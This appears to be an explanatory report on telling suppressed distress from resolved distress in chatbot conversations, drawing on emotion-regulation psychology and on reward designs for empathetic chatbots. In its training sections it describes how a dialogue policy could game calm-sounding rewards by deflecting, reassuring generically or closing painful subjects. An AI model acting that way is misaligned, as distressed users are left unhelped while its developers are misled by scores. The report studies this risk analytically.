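# Telling suppressed distress from resolved distress in conversation transcripts

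## What separates suppressed distress from resolved distress?

Suppressed distress, in a conversation with a chatbot, is distress that a person still feels but has stopped expressing because of how the conversation went. Resolved distress is distress that a person has stopped expressing because they feel better. The two can look identical at the end of a transcript, which is often the only evidence a chatbot's developer has. The problem grows as people take their troubles to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Most of the relevant research is on therapy, counselling and medical conversations between people.

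### Two chats with the same ending

Two invented chats begin with the same message, sent shortly after midnight. The user says she can't sleep because her manager harshly criticized her work in front of the whole team, and she keeps replaying it.

In one chat, the chatbot asks the user what her manager actually said. She writes that he called her report careless because of two wrong figures. While explaining where the figures came from, she notices that both were in a spreadsheet a colleague had sent her that morning. She is still annoyed that her manager criticized her in public, but she no longer thinks her job is in danger, and the chatbot helps her draft two sentences to send him after breakfast. Her last message reads, "OK, I'm fine now. Thanks, going to bed."

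In the other chat, the chatbot answers with a breathing exercise and advice about screens at bedtime. She writes that sleep isn't really the problem; she felt humiliated. The chatbot replies that everybody gets criticised at work and that she can choose to treat it as feedback. "I guess," she writes. The chatbot recaps the breathing exercise and wishes her a restful night. Her heart is still pounding, but she sees no point in explaining it again. Her last message is "OK, I'm fine now. Thanks, going to bed."

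The bad replies are ordinary ones, such as treating a complex emotional state as a mere choice, or wrapping up just after the user has shared something vulnerable. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating realistic conversations, gives both as examples from a list of more than 35 kinds of chatbot problem.

Someone who read both transcripts in full would probably guess right, since the middles differ, but reading only the last message would give them no better than chance. Even in the happier chat, the only evidence of how she feels is what she says, and people thank chatbots out of habit. We know how she feels in either chat only because the chats are invented.

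### Expressed and underlying distress

Expressed distress is what a reader or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can find in a person's words. Underlying distress is how bad the person feels, whether or not they say so. Each can be high or low.

| | Expressed distress high | Expressed distress low |
|---|---|---|
| **Underlying distress high** | The person feels bad and says so. | The person feels bad and the words do not show it. |
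| **Underlying distress low** | The person sounds worse than they feel, as when someone describes a late bus in the language of catastrophe. | The person feels all right and sounds it. |

In both chats, the user starts out distressed and expresses it. By the end, neither user expresses distress, but the one who gave up still feels it, while the one who worked the problem through does not. A measure that scores only the words records the same change in both chats and doesn't show whether the distress remains.

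Suppression means that the conversation lowers expressed distress without lowering underlying distress. Resolution means that expressed distress falls because underlying distress has fallen. Both definitions specify a cause because a person can be in the top right without any suppression. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One of them, whose depression had worsened despite medication, asked how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. The question looks like a search query, but nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot had discouraged a franker one.

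Real cases also don't always fit into one cell of a four-cell table. A person may feel somewhat better and hide their remaining distress, so that one chat contains both resolution and suppression.

Much of what developers and researchers measure is expressed distress. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined chats in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling or company. It rated the tone of each user's messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared the first three with the last three. The chats typically ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic cautioned that the analysis covers "only expressed language" and that people may lay out a problem early on and then discuss it in more neutral terms, which would raise the score with no change in mood. It did call the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring,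 which is fair, since a chatbot that made people sound steadily worse would have shown up in the scores. But a user who gives up raises the score, as does a user who feels better, and the average doesn't show how many there were of each.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 45 students to practise mindfulness for 30 days with a static website, a general-purpose chatbot, or a chatbot built around dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions. A program scored each message to the chatbots from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive), and students picked one of five emoji for their mood before and after practice. The text score rose by an average of 4.28 points with the therapy-based chatbot and 1.59 with the general one, but changes in self-reported mood did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 42 students finished, so the trial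 could easily have missed a real difference in mood, and the structured exercises may simply have prompted more positive sentences. The result is therefore not evidence that students were hiding distress, and Ye and colleagues decline to treat the text score as a measure of emotional state.

Evaluations of emotional-support systems rely on the same kind of evidence. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) rates mood improvement out of five, and gives a four when the user shows signs of comfort or reduced negative emotion "through language or attitude". The calm last message might get a four in both chats, although the scale also has a low score for perfunctory replies, which a careful rater could give to the chat with the breathing exercise. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) has a language model play the patient in one set-up,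 and includes an evaluation prompt that asks whether the patient's emotional issue "has been solved". With a simulated patient, there is no person whose underlying distress anyone could check.

Counts of people at risk have the same limit. According to an OpenAI figure reported by Michigan Public, 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, or about 1.35 million of 900 million, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The count leaves out anyone who has the same thoughts but doesn't type them, so a drop next year could mean either that fewer people are in danger or that fewer are saying so.

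### Hiding a feeling, and having a reason to

Psychologists use the word suppression in a sense close to this report's, but not identical. *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002) defines expressive suppression as "inhibiting the outward signs of inner feelings" and contrasts it with reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently so that it has less emotional force. In Gross's main experiment, people watched a short film of an arm amputation. Some were told to think about it in a way that made them feel nothing, some were told to hide their reactions, and a control group simply watched. Hiding and reappraising both reduced visible disgust. Reappraising also reduced the disgust people felt, while hiding left it unchanged and increased the body's stress response, measured through circulation and skin conductance.

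This experiment is about as close as a laboratory comes to the two chats. An observer who saw only the faces would have seen less disgust in both groups. The groups differed in their sensor readings and in their answers when asked how they felt. A transcript has no sensor readings, and if the chatbot asks how the user feels, the answer is one more piece of expressed distress.

The finding has held up reasonably well. *Psychological Resilience*, a review, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) in which expressive suppression had a large effect on what people showed and no consistent effect on how bad they felt. Suppression can reduce pleasant feelings, however. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), 180 women watched sad, neutral and amusing films. Half had to keep their faces still, and they showed less emotion and reported less amusement than the others. *Reappraising suppression*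 distinguishes two other kinds of suppression, in which people try to push away the thought or the feeling itself. Neither kind necessarily shows in what a person types.

These experiments don't apply directly to chatbots. They concern faces more than typed words, and the participants hid their feelings because an experimenter told them to. In a chat, the pressure to hide feelings comes from the other speaker's replies.

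*How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses* (Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues, 2025) shows that kind of pressure between people. It draws on interviews with 27 young Australian women with a history of self-harm, more than half of whom recalled a parent or clinician dismissing it. One woman's parents saw her injuries and never mentioned them again, and she took this to mean that self-harm was something to hide. Another noticed that her psychologist was uncomfortable and no longer wanted to talk about it. The distress had not always eased, since some of the women harmed themselves more severely or attempted suicide after feeling dismissed. The women were recalling responses from adults, not software, and Rheinberger and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether a bad response makes people less willing to disclose again.

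There is clearer evidence that a chatbot's replies can encourage people to share more than that they can discourage sharing. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), 21 American users said in interviews that a chatbot's understanding and helpfulness led them to share more sensitive things than they otherwise would have. The amount of distress in a transcript therefore depends partly on the replies as well as on how the person feels. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that replies can also discourage sharing, because users can experience a scripted refusal or an automatic hotline referral as rejection. However, it is a conceptual paper and does not test whether people then go quiet.

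People may also be reticent even with a good listener. *Survivors' experiences of informal social support in coping and recovering* reports interviews with people who lived through the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Thirteen said they were reluctant to talk, most often because they did not want to burden or upset family and friends. Their reluctance had no obvious link to how badly off they were. Six of the seven people with mild scores on the psychological measures reported it, as did three of the six with moderate scores and four of the five with severe ones. The sample is tiny, but it gives reason not to treat silence as a measure of distress. *Regulation of positive and negative emotion* adds that people conceal negative feelings to avoid unwanted questions, which is a form of privacy.

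Others wait, like some of the mothers in *Decisions to Disclose Suicide Attempt History*, who told their children part of the story or put off the conversation until they felt ready. Some people look for distraction. Gross's examples include counting ceiling tiles when a conversation turns upsetting, and telling a friend the night before an exam that you would rather talk about something else. He regards emotion regulation as "neither inherently good nor bad", which seems right for chats too. A user who drops the subject at midnight and returns to it with her sister on Saturday has not come to any harm. She may still be very distressed when she logs off, but the chatbot's replies did not make her stop talking about it, and a system that kept pressing her to open up would be a nuisance or worse.

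### Policies, rewards and signatures

Training can affect whether a chatbot suppresses a user's distress or helps resolve it. A dialogue policy is the trained system's way of choosing its next reply from the conversation so far. For example, it determines how likely the chatbot is to answer the opening complaint by asking what the manager said or by suggesting a breathing exercise. A reward is a number that scores a reply or a whole conversation during training. The optimizer is the training process that changes the policy to raise the reward, based only on that number. If the reward reflects only how calm the last message sounds, the two chats get the same reward, and training does not favour the question about the manager over the breathing exercise. Whether it favours the breathing exercise depends on the exact formula for the reward.

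A signature is a measurable pattern in a transcript, proposed as evidence of suppression or of resolution. Two people applying the same rule should mostly agree on whether the pattern is there, so a vague sense that the chat went badly doesn't count. A suppression detector is a rule or model that uses one or more signatures to score how likely suppression is.

Researchers have to check a signature of suppression against a criterion, a measure from outside the transcript, such as a questionnaire that the person fills in the next day. Without one, the test is circular, because anyone who labels chats as suppressed based on their short replies will find that short replies predict suppression. A useful signature also has to appear more often in suppressed chats than in resolved ones. A calm last message appears in both, so seeing one doesn't change the odds that the distress was suppressed.

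Five signatures are plausible enough to examine, and each has an innocent explanation that competes with the worrying one.

- Abrupt topic shifts: the user drops a painful subject and asks about something unrelated, perhaps because talking about it was getting nowhere, or perhaps because she had said enough for one night.
- Shrinking disclosure: the messages carry less and less personal detail, but people also strip out detail for privacy, as did participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) who "depersonalized" what they told chatbots about their mental health.
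- Short, compliant replies: "I guess" and "thanks, that helps" can be a way of giving up, or the person may have calmed down and run out of things to say, like the participant in *Moodie* (2026), a study of chatbots for fear of missing out, who "felt less emotional" and then didn't know how to answer a long reply.
- The same complaint returning later: a trouble that comes back next week may never have eased, or it may be the kind that comes and goes, and 28% of the people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to a chatbot because an existing condition had got worse.
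- Disengagement: the user leaves, which in the same survey was how things ended for a person who went to sleep frustrated after repeated helpline referrals, and also for one who had calmed down enough to call a therapist in the morning.

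## How could training teach a dialogue system to quiet distress without easing it?

Training can teach a chatbot to quiet distress without easing it when the reward rises as users sound calmer, regardless of how they feel. Suppose a developer gives one point if the user's last message is calm and none otherwise, and the chatbot tries two replies during training to a user whose manager criticized her report. Asking what the manager said leads to a calm ending in seven chats out of ten; in the other three, recounting the details upsets her more. Suggesting a breathing exercise leads to a calm ending in nine out of ten, mostly because she stops explaining. The average rewards are 0.7 and 0.9, so training makes the breathing exercise more likely, even though the developer didn't intend to silence users.

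If the reward depends on how much distress a user expresses, suppressing distress earns the same reward as resolving it, so training will favour whichever the system can do more reliably.

Four recent training methods avoid the crudest version of this problem by using simulated users, whose feelings or needs can be stored as numbers that the training program reads directly.

### Training on a simulated user's feelings

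Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort people, using a second language model to simulate the person in trouble. Each chat starts from one of 500 scenarios, which gives the simulated user a personality, a backstory and a hidden intention, such as wanting to hear that a quarrel was not their fault. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how this character would react, raises or lowers a 0-to-100 emotion score by up to ten points, and writes the user's next message to match the new score. The chat ends at a turn limit, or sooner if the score reaches 0 or 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The optimizer makes the replies from high-scoring chats more likely, and the process repeats.

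A single score can't show whether a user has calmed down but lost trust in the chatbot. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks two numbers, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship, which is roughly how much the user trusts the chatbot and wants to keep talking. Each scenario sets a starting value, a success value and a failure value for each number. Each number is scored from 0 at its starting value to +1 at its success value or −1 at its failure value, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

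Suppose negative emotion starts at 80 and falls to 55, halfway to the success level of 30, which scores +0.5. Suppose the relationship rating starts at 45 and falls to 36, a fifth of the way to the failure level of 0, which scores −0.2. The reward is the average, (0.5 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.15, so the chat counts as a modest success even though the user trusts the chatbot less.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, start from what the user needs. They use three numbers, for the need to feel understood, the need to have one's emotions recognized, and the need for help in moving forward. Zero on all three means that the chatbot has met every need. A judge model scores how far each reply moves each number, and the reward is the drop in the distance from zero:

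r = d(before) − d(after), where d = √(x² + y² + z²)

Needs of 0, 4 and 3 are at a distance of 5 from zero. A reply that fully meets the second need leaves 0, 0 and 3, which reduces the distance to 3 and earns a reward of 2.

A good question may hurt before it helps, and a reward based only on the next message would also discourage such questions. Zhang and colleagues give each reply credit for later progress as well as for its immediate effect. Zhu and colleagues combine the result of the whole chat with credit for each turn's change. Without the per-turn credit, their trained model averaged −4.9 instead of +22.4.

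*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) objects that such rewards keep the same priorities throughout a conversation, while a user may want reassurance at first, then understanding, then advice. Its method, CARE, writes a new scoring scheme at every turn, with a weight for each of the three kinds of need and detailed criteria under each. In one example, about a possible breakup, the weights are 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for emotion and 0.25 for moving forward. A reply that scored 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 on these would get a weighted total of 0.53. This total replaces the RLVER or MICA reward.

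All four methods raised scores a great deal. The rows below use different scales, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | Final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| EIBench | Average reward, multiplied by 100 | −22.4 | +22.4 |
| MICA | Score on EMPA, a test built on long support chats | 15.7 | 58.2 |
| CARE, in the RLVER set-up | Summary index on EMPA, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge | 15.95 | 83.54 |

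Language models produced all of these scores, and the size of the gains depends heavily on which model is used. The score of the model trained on EIBench fell from +22.4 to +16.6 when a simulator from a different model family played the user. CARE's index was 83.54 with the original judge, 95.77 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 38.44 with GPT-5.5. CARE still beat the earlier methods under all three judges, so its improvement isn't specific to one of them.

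### Does the simulated user have anything to hide?

RLVER and EIBench give the simulated user something like an underlying state, a score that is set before each message and shapes it. A simulator could in principle have a score of 20 and write "OK, I'm fine," but its instructions discourage this. In RLVER, a low score calls for negative feedback. Zhu and colleagues tell the simulator to match its tone to its current state, so that it is sharp and closed-off when anger is high, short and cold when trust is low, and never obliged to be polite. These rules make an angry customer believable, but they rarely produce a user like the one in the second midnight chat, who is polite and still miserable. A policy trained with such simulators can learn that calm words mean a calm person, because in its training chats they nearly always do.

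The RLVER score also measures something other than distress. Wang and colleagues define it as a mixture of emotion and participation, meaning how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A character whose marriage has just ended could score 90 because the chat is going well, which may matter a good deal to them but doesn't restore the marriage. Wang and colleagues cite strong correlations between the score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. These correlations support the score more as a measure of the chat than of the trouble that led to it.

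MICA keeps its needs vector separate from the user's words, which looks safer, but the vector is only as good as the judge that updates it. In a sample chat printed by Zhang and colleagues, a user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the judge gives 11 of the 12 replies the same score, one point on each need. Such coarse scoring would make it hard to tell a reply that helped the user from one that merely sounded kind. But this is only one cheerful chat, and the judge may distinguish between replies better when the user is in trouble.

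CARE takes the user's state out of the reward. An evaluator marks the reply against a scheme based on the conversation so far, so the policy earns nothing directly when a user goes quiet. However, when Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort user messages by emotion, they found that the schemes gave more weight to emotional support after negative messages than after positive ones. This is sensible if people write what they feel, but if a user has begun to hide her distress, the policy gets less credit for asking about her feelings when asking would matter most.

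Wang and colleagues came closest to testing guarded users when they built a second simulator that was harder to please and more reserved. By their measure, it expressed 63.6% of its emotions and needs, against 78.6% for the standard one. Their best model scored 66.4 after training with the reserved simulator and 79.2 after training with the standard one. For a version that did not reason before replying, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Training with the reserved simulator gave worse results even when the test users were reserved too. Wang and colleagues suggest that such users give a policy too little feedback to learn from. Because the second simulator was also harder to please, reticence may not be the main cause, but a developer who wants a high score would still have good reason to choose simulated users who express themselves openly.

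### Would it pay to end the subject?

None of these rewards depends on what happens after the last turn. A policy receives the same reward for a user who would lie awake until four as for one who would sleep, provided that their scores match when the chat ends. Whether a policy can gain reward by ending the chat early depends on the method.

In RLVER, the simulated user may say goodbye when its score reaches 100, and it also leaves when the score is very low. A transcript might show the user leaving in both cases, but the reward is 1 in the first and roughly 0 in the second. A brush-off is therefore rewarded only if the simulator responds positively to it. The standard simulator sometimes responds positively to general encouragement that misses what the user wanted. A cheerful change of subject might also raise the score, particularly because enjoyment of the chat is part of it.

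EIBench could instead reward a model for changing nothing, because a chat that leaves both numbers where they started scores zero, and zero is a good result in some scenes. In the Defense scenes, a user puts the chatbot under pressure, for instance by demanding a refund after the deadline. All 15 existing models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero on these scenes, and the best scored −2.4. A policy that drew the user into small talk and changed nothing would have beaten them all. The simulator stops a chat that has decayed into empty pleasantries, but the chat's final numbers still count. Zhu and colleagues' own trained model averaged +0.2 on these scenes, but in their sample chat it addresses the complaint rather than making small talk, asking what went wrong with the product and offering a credit and a fix.

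MICA gives a policy the least incentive to close a subject. Apart from a small discount on later turns, its rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because each turn starts at the distance where the previous one ended and the intermediate terms cancel. If a user starts at a distance of 10 and stops at 6, the policy receives a total reward of 4 and misses the remaining 6. Stopping there is therefore the better choice only if further talk would make things worse. In practice, putting more weight on long-run results lengthened test chats from an average of about 27 turns to 32. Zhang and colleagues welcome this because a long-run reward discourages replies that end the conversation prematurely, but it could also prolong conversations that the user wants to end.

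CARE's training chats run for a fixed eight turns, and it scores each reply separately, with no bonus for ending the subject. The evaluator also scores closing remarks, so whether training discourages premature ones depends on whether the evaluator can recognize them.

### From a reply to a silence

If a policy did learn to quiet people, it would have to do so through its replies, and several ordinary kinds of reply could have that effect.

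The most direct method the system could learn is deflection. For example, a user mentions her father's funeral and the chatbot asks about her weekend plans. She may be glad of the distraction, or she may conclude that the funeral is not a welcome topic. In either case, her next message could be about the weekend, and a reward based on the tone of that message would rise.

Advice can close a subject by treating it as settled, as the breathing exercise did in the second midnight chat. Emotion rewards seem to help prevent this. Early in Wang and colleagues' training, replies that gave advice lowered the emotion score by about four points on average. Advice stayed rare throughout, but in their best model it eventually raised the score, which suggests that the policy had learned when to offer it. A reward for solving the user's problem quickly would instead encourage the policy to give advice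 too soon.

Reassurance is harder to catch because it sounds supportive. "You'll be fine, everyone goes through this" leaves the user with little to add unless she is willing to argue. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without a reasoning step drifted towards safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", yet their emotion scores still rose from 13.3 to 61.7 and 68.3. These models also got better at giving specific suggestions, so stock phrases can't account for the whole gain, but a policy can evidently earn much of this reward while relying on them. To discourage this, EIBench's simulator gives less credit to a strategy after its second or third use.

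A stock crisis message can have the same effect. It may be the right reply to someone in danger, but if it appears every time a user writes a certain word, she can work out which word triggers it and avoid that word. She might write "tired of everything" instead of "suicidal", which a filter for explicit terms would miss. Others may stop writing, like the person in Ajmani and colleagues' survey who went to sleep frustrated after repeated helpline referrals. We can't tell from that person's silence whether the danger had passed or whether the referrals were wrong.

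The chatbot can also withdraw by giving shorter replies or no longer asking questions, which leaves the user with less and less to respond to. Zhu and colleagues found a change in reply length that could be a mild form of this. Before training, the model's replies grew from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth. Late in training, they peaked at 122 characters in the third turn and shrank to 109 by the eighth, although length was not part of the reward. Length alone can't show whether the trained model was withdrawing. The untrained model may just have been padding its replies as users grew more difficult, in which case the shorter ones are an improvement.

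### Evidence from people

None of these four studies shows a trained system suppressing a real user's distress, and none was designed to look for it. On this evidence, the claim that training produces suppression is an inference from the incentives that training creates.

Two of the studies used human evaluators. Zhu and colleagues had annotators play the user from a written profile, talk to two anonymous chatbots side by side and choose the one that handled the scene better. Over 4,416 comparisons, the resulting ranking of models agreed well with the main simulator's (rank correlation 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators were acting, so they could report which chatbot they would have preferred but had no distress of their own for it to ease or suppress. Huang and colleagues asked 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology to pick the best reply from three systems.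 They chose CARE's 51.5% of the time, about twice as often as either rival's. This is respectable evidence that CARE's replies are better written and show better judgment, but it comes from onlookers, and the person who received such a reply might have felt differently an hour later.

The problem would be harder with real users, because they have no emotion score for the training program to read. The reward would have to come from ratings, from the words themselves or from whether people return. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation. A policy can also raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which Wang and colleagues call reward hacking and describe as a pervasive challenge in large-scale training. They checked whether their policy was scoring higher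 merely by writing more, and concluded that it wasn't. That check would not catch a policy that had learned to close a painful subject in one polite sentence.

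## What can show that distress was hidden rather than gone?

Evidence from outside the transcript can show that someone hid their distress, although each kind misses some people. The user in the second midnight chat wrote that she was fine while her heart was pounding. A heart-rate monitor would have detected that, and a questionnaire the next morning might have shown that she was still upset. Researchers could use either measure to test whether a signature such as short replies indicates hidden distress.

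Even a perfect measure of distress could show only that the user still felt bad. It couldn't show that the chatbot's replies were the reason she stopped saying so, because she might have stopped with any listener.

### What could serve as a criterion?

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire after the chat | How the person says they feel | People who hide distress from questionnaires too, or don't recognize it in themselves |
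| Heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance | Bodily arousal | Distress without arousal; it also picks up effort, surprise and excitement |
| An expert's judgement | Signs that an untrained reader would overlook | Anything that leaves no trace in the material the expert sees |
| Later behaviour | Whether the person sleeps, seeks help or raises the problem again | People who carry on as usual while feeling terrible |
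| Clinical outcomes | Hospital admissions, self-harm, changes of medication | The great majority of distress, which never reaches a clinic |

*Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 102 studies that used software to analyse the text of mental health care provided by people. Of these, 31 used clinicians' ratings as the ground truth, 29 used patients' own reports and 26 used raters' annotations. Annotations are the weakest of the three for showing that distress was hidden when the raters see only the conversation that the software analyses. They can show that the software's judgments match people's, but if people can't tell suppressed distress from resolved distress in a transcript, software that agrees with them can't either.

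Questionnaires are inexpensive, and researchers can use them to ask about the conversation as well as the person's mood, as therapy researchers do when they ask about strains in the therapeutic relationship. But someone who told a chatbot she was fine may give the same answer on a questionnaire.

If users who hide distress in a chat also hide it on a questionnaire, a useful sign of hidden distress can look weaker than it is. Suppose that 200 users end their chats calmly, of whom 80 are still distressed and 120 feel better. Short replies appear in 60% of the distressed users' chats and 20% of the others'. Now suppose that half of the distressed users say on the questionnaire that they are fine. The researcher counts 40 people as distressed and 160 as recovered. If short replies are equally common among distressed users who admit it and those who don't, they appear in 24 of the 40 chats (60%)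 and 48 of the 160 (30%), so the difference between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30.

The problem could be worse, because the people who hide distress from a questionnaire may also be the ones who give short replies. If all 40 people who hid their distress gave short replies, but only 8 of the 40 who reported it did, the researcher would find short replies in 20% of the "distressed" chats and 40% of the "recovered" ones, and would wrongly conclude that short replies are a sign of recovery.

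### People who look healthy on a questionnaire

*The Illusion of Mental Health*, by Shedler, Mayman and Manis (1993), is the best-known attempt to identify people who hide their distress when answering questionnaires. They argued that some people who score as healthy on standard scales are well, while others are distressed but deny it, perhaps even to themselves.

The participants filled in a neuroticism scale, a questionnaire on which anxious and unhappy people tend to score high. They also described their earliest childhood memories and answered questions about the mood of each memory and how they saw themselves and other people in it. An experienced, psychoanalytically trained clinician read these accounts and judged each writer healthy or distressed. The participants then did stressful tasks in a laboratory, such as mental arithmetic and making up stories about threatening pictures, while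 instruments recorded their heart rate and blood pressure.

Of the 27 people with low neuroticism scores, the clinician judged 18 to be distressed. Under stress, those 18 people's hearts worked harder than the hearts of people whom both the scale and the clinician rated healthy. The measure of this work was the rate pressure product, which is systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) multiplied by heart rate and divided by 100. Shedler and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a second study, in which college students rather than the clinician judged the memories.

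The result is encouraging for finding hidden distress in text, because the clinician worked from written accounts. If it is right, a skilled reader can detect distress that the writer doesn't report, and the writer's physical responses confirm it.

However, Taylor, Lerner and colleagues (2003, *Are Self-Enhancing Cognitions Associated With Healthy or Unhealthy Biological Profiles?*) repeated the procedure with 92 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, and did not get the same result. They used the same memory test, a clinician with similar training and the original stress tasks. They also had participants count backwards by sevens and thirteens while an experimenter urged them to go faster. Participants filled in the questionnaires under code numbers, at computers about ten feet apart. This should have made them less inclined to hide distress out of embarrassment, but it would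 not have stopped anyone from hiding it from themselves.

In Taylor and colleagues' study, a clinician judged 14 of the 49 people with low neuroticism scores (29%) to be distressed, compared with two thirds in the original study. Those 14 did not differ from the other 35 in their cardiovascular response or in cortisol, a stress hormone. There was also no difference when trained students judged who was distressed. Careless reading is unlikely to explain these results, because the clinician's ratings agreed reasonably well with the students' (a correlation of 0.58).

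A group of 14 is small enough that a study could miss a moderate difference. Taylor and colleagues had also excluded anyone who was in mental health treatment or taking medication for it, which may have removed some of the people who were hiding the most distress. But the original comparison was no more reliable, with 18 people in one group and 9 in the other. Both teams also had a position to defend. Shedler and colleagues were arguing for clinical judgement, and Taylor had long argued that flattering beliefs about oneself are good for one's health. The 1993 finding is best treated as unconfirmed.

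Heim (1999), in *A Validity Study of the MMPI-2*, tried a related approach with 57 participants, who made up stories about pictures and then did stressful tasks. Heim scored the stories with a clinical rating system, and the ratings did not track changes in heart rate or blood pressure. This isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, because Heim used different material and a different scoring system. Heim concluded that denial can distort the story ratings too, which would make storytelling a poor way to get around denial.

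Heim did find modest evidence that an anxiety scale from the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, was more accurate when Heim took account of a separate scale designed to detect denial. A study of chatbot users could similarly ask about distress, measure the tendency to deny it, and give less weight to reports of feeling fine from people who score high on denial.

The heart measurements also have a weakness, because they record how someone reacts to arithmetic or an unpleasant picture. A contented person who hates arithmetic might show a larger response than an unhappy person who finds it absorbing.

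### An interview category checked against skin conductance

Research on the Adult Attachment Interview comes closer to testing whether hidden distress leaves a recognizable pattern in a transcript. The interviewer asks an adult about childhood relationships with their parents, including painful experiences, and trained coders classify the transcript by how the person talks about these relationships and experiences. People classified as "dismissing" tend to distance themselves from the subject, playing down attachments and the feelings that go with them. Psychologists call this a deactivating strategy.

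In *Psychophysiology in Attachment Interviews*, Dozier and Kobak (1992) measured the skin conductance of 50 college students during attachment interviews. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which people can't easily control. When the interviewer asked about separation, rejection and threats from their parents, students who relied on deactivating strategies played the subject down, but their skin conductance rose markedly.

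Attachment Parenting International's *Child Development Journal Looks at Links between New Moms and Attachment* summarizes an experiment with similar findings in a different setting, involving 53 women expecting their first child. When women whom the interview classed as dismissing heard a baby cry, their skin conductance rose. A measure of how their heart rate varied with their breathing also rose, but it fell in women classed as secure.

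The meaning of the sweating is less clear. In an experiment with 148 adults, people who tended to avoid closeness had larger skin-conductance responses to every stressful task, not only to conversations about relationships. Among 100 women interviewed about their childhoods and about a neutral subject, the more avoidant ones had a rise in skin conductance on both subjects, and it persisted while they rested. Their heart rates did not follow this pattern. These people may have been hiding pain about their parents, or they may simply have been tense because strangers were questioning them in a laboratory.

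The method would be hard to apply to chatbot conversations. In the interview, everyone answers the same questions about painful subjects, so coders can compare people's answers. A chat about a harsh manager has no set questions and may end after six messages. The dismissing category also describes a lasting style of talking about attachment, not a reaction to one listener's replies. Dozier and Kobak did not vary what the interviewer said.

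### Denials of suicidal thoughts

Clinical outcomes can show that a convincing denial hid distress. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or immediately after leaving. In their last communication about suicidal thoughts, 78% had denied having them. Only 49% had made an earlier attempt, so a history of attempts wouldn't have identified everyone at risk either.

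These figures show that a denial is weak grounds for reassurance when staff already have reason to worry about someone. Some of these patients may have answered truthfully, because suicidal thoughts can be absent in the morning and return by evening. The figures also don't show how likely suicide is after a denial, because every patient in the review had died. Many patients who survive also deny having suicidal thoughts, and how much a denial should reassure staff depends partly on how common suicide is among everyone who makes one.

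Researchers at a trauma centre in Tennessee compared some patients' denials with other evidence. They examined the records of 128 people who had survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds (Psychiatric News, 2018). Of these, 71% said they had attempted suicide and 29% denied it. Psychiatric staff noted suspicious circumstances for 16 of those who denied it, or about 40%, in some cases because a witness gave a different account or the patient's own story was inconsistent. The others may have had real accidents, or they may have told more consistent stories.

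Patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely to go home rather than to inpatient care. Some of that difference is appropriate, since people who shoot themselves by accident don't need a psychiatric ward. But the difference also gives patients who want to go home an obvious reason to deny an attempt. A chatbot that responds to certain words with a crisis message creates a similar but milder incentive.

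A person who denies suicidal thoughts may still show signs of distress. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman studied 157 patients who died by suicide, comparing those who had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked with those who had admitted them. Clinicians had recorded anxiety or agitation and sleep problems for most of the patients in their last 30 days of life. Both are also common among people who are in no danger, so they are poor warning signs on their own. A chatbot also can't see agitation as a clinician can, because it has only what the person types.

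What a person types may also depend on who is reading. The NPR story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had told them that she was depressed. According to her mother, neither they nor her best friend knew how bad it was, and her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations in which she had told ChatGPT what she had kept from them. A transcript of her therapy sessions would have left out what the chat log contained. Someone else might tell a sister what they keep from a chatbot.

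### From words to feelings

Studies of ordinary emotion suggest that counting emotion words is a poor way to measure feelings. In 2019, Ethan Kross and colleagues compared young adults' reports of how they felt during the day with the emotion words in their Facebook posts. The word counts did not correlate with the reported feelings, but human readers' ratings of the same posts did. In 2020, Jessie Sun and colleagues reported on 185 people who wore devices that recorded snippets of their everyday speech. Standard counts of positive and negative words were not significantly related to how the speakers said they felt at the time.

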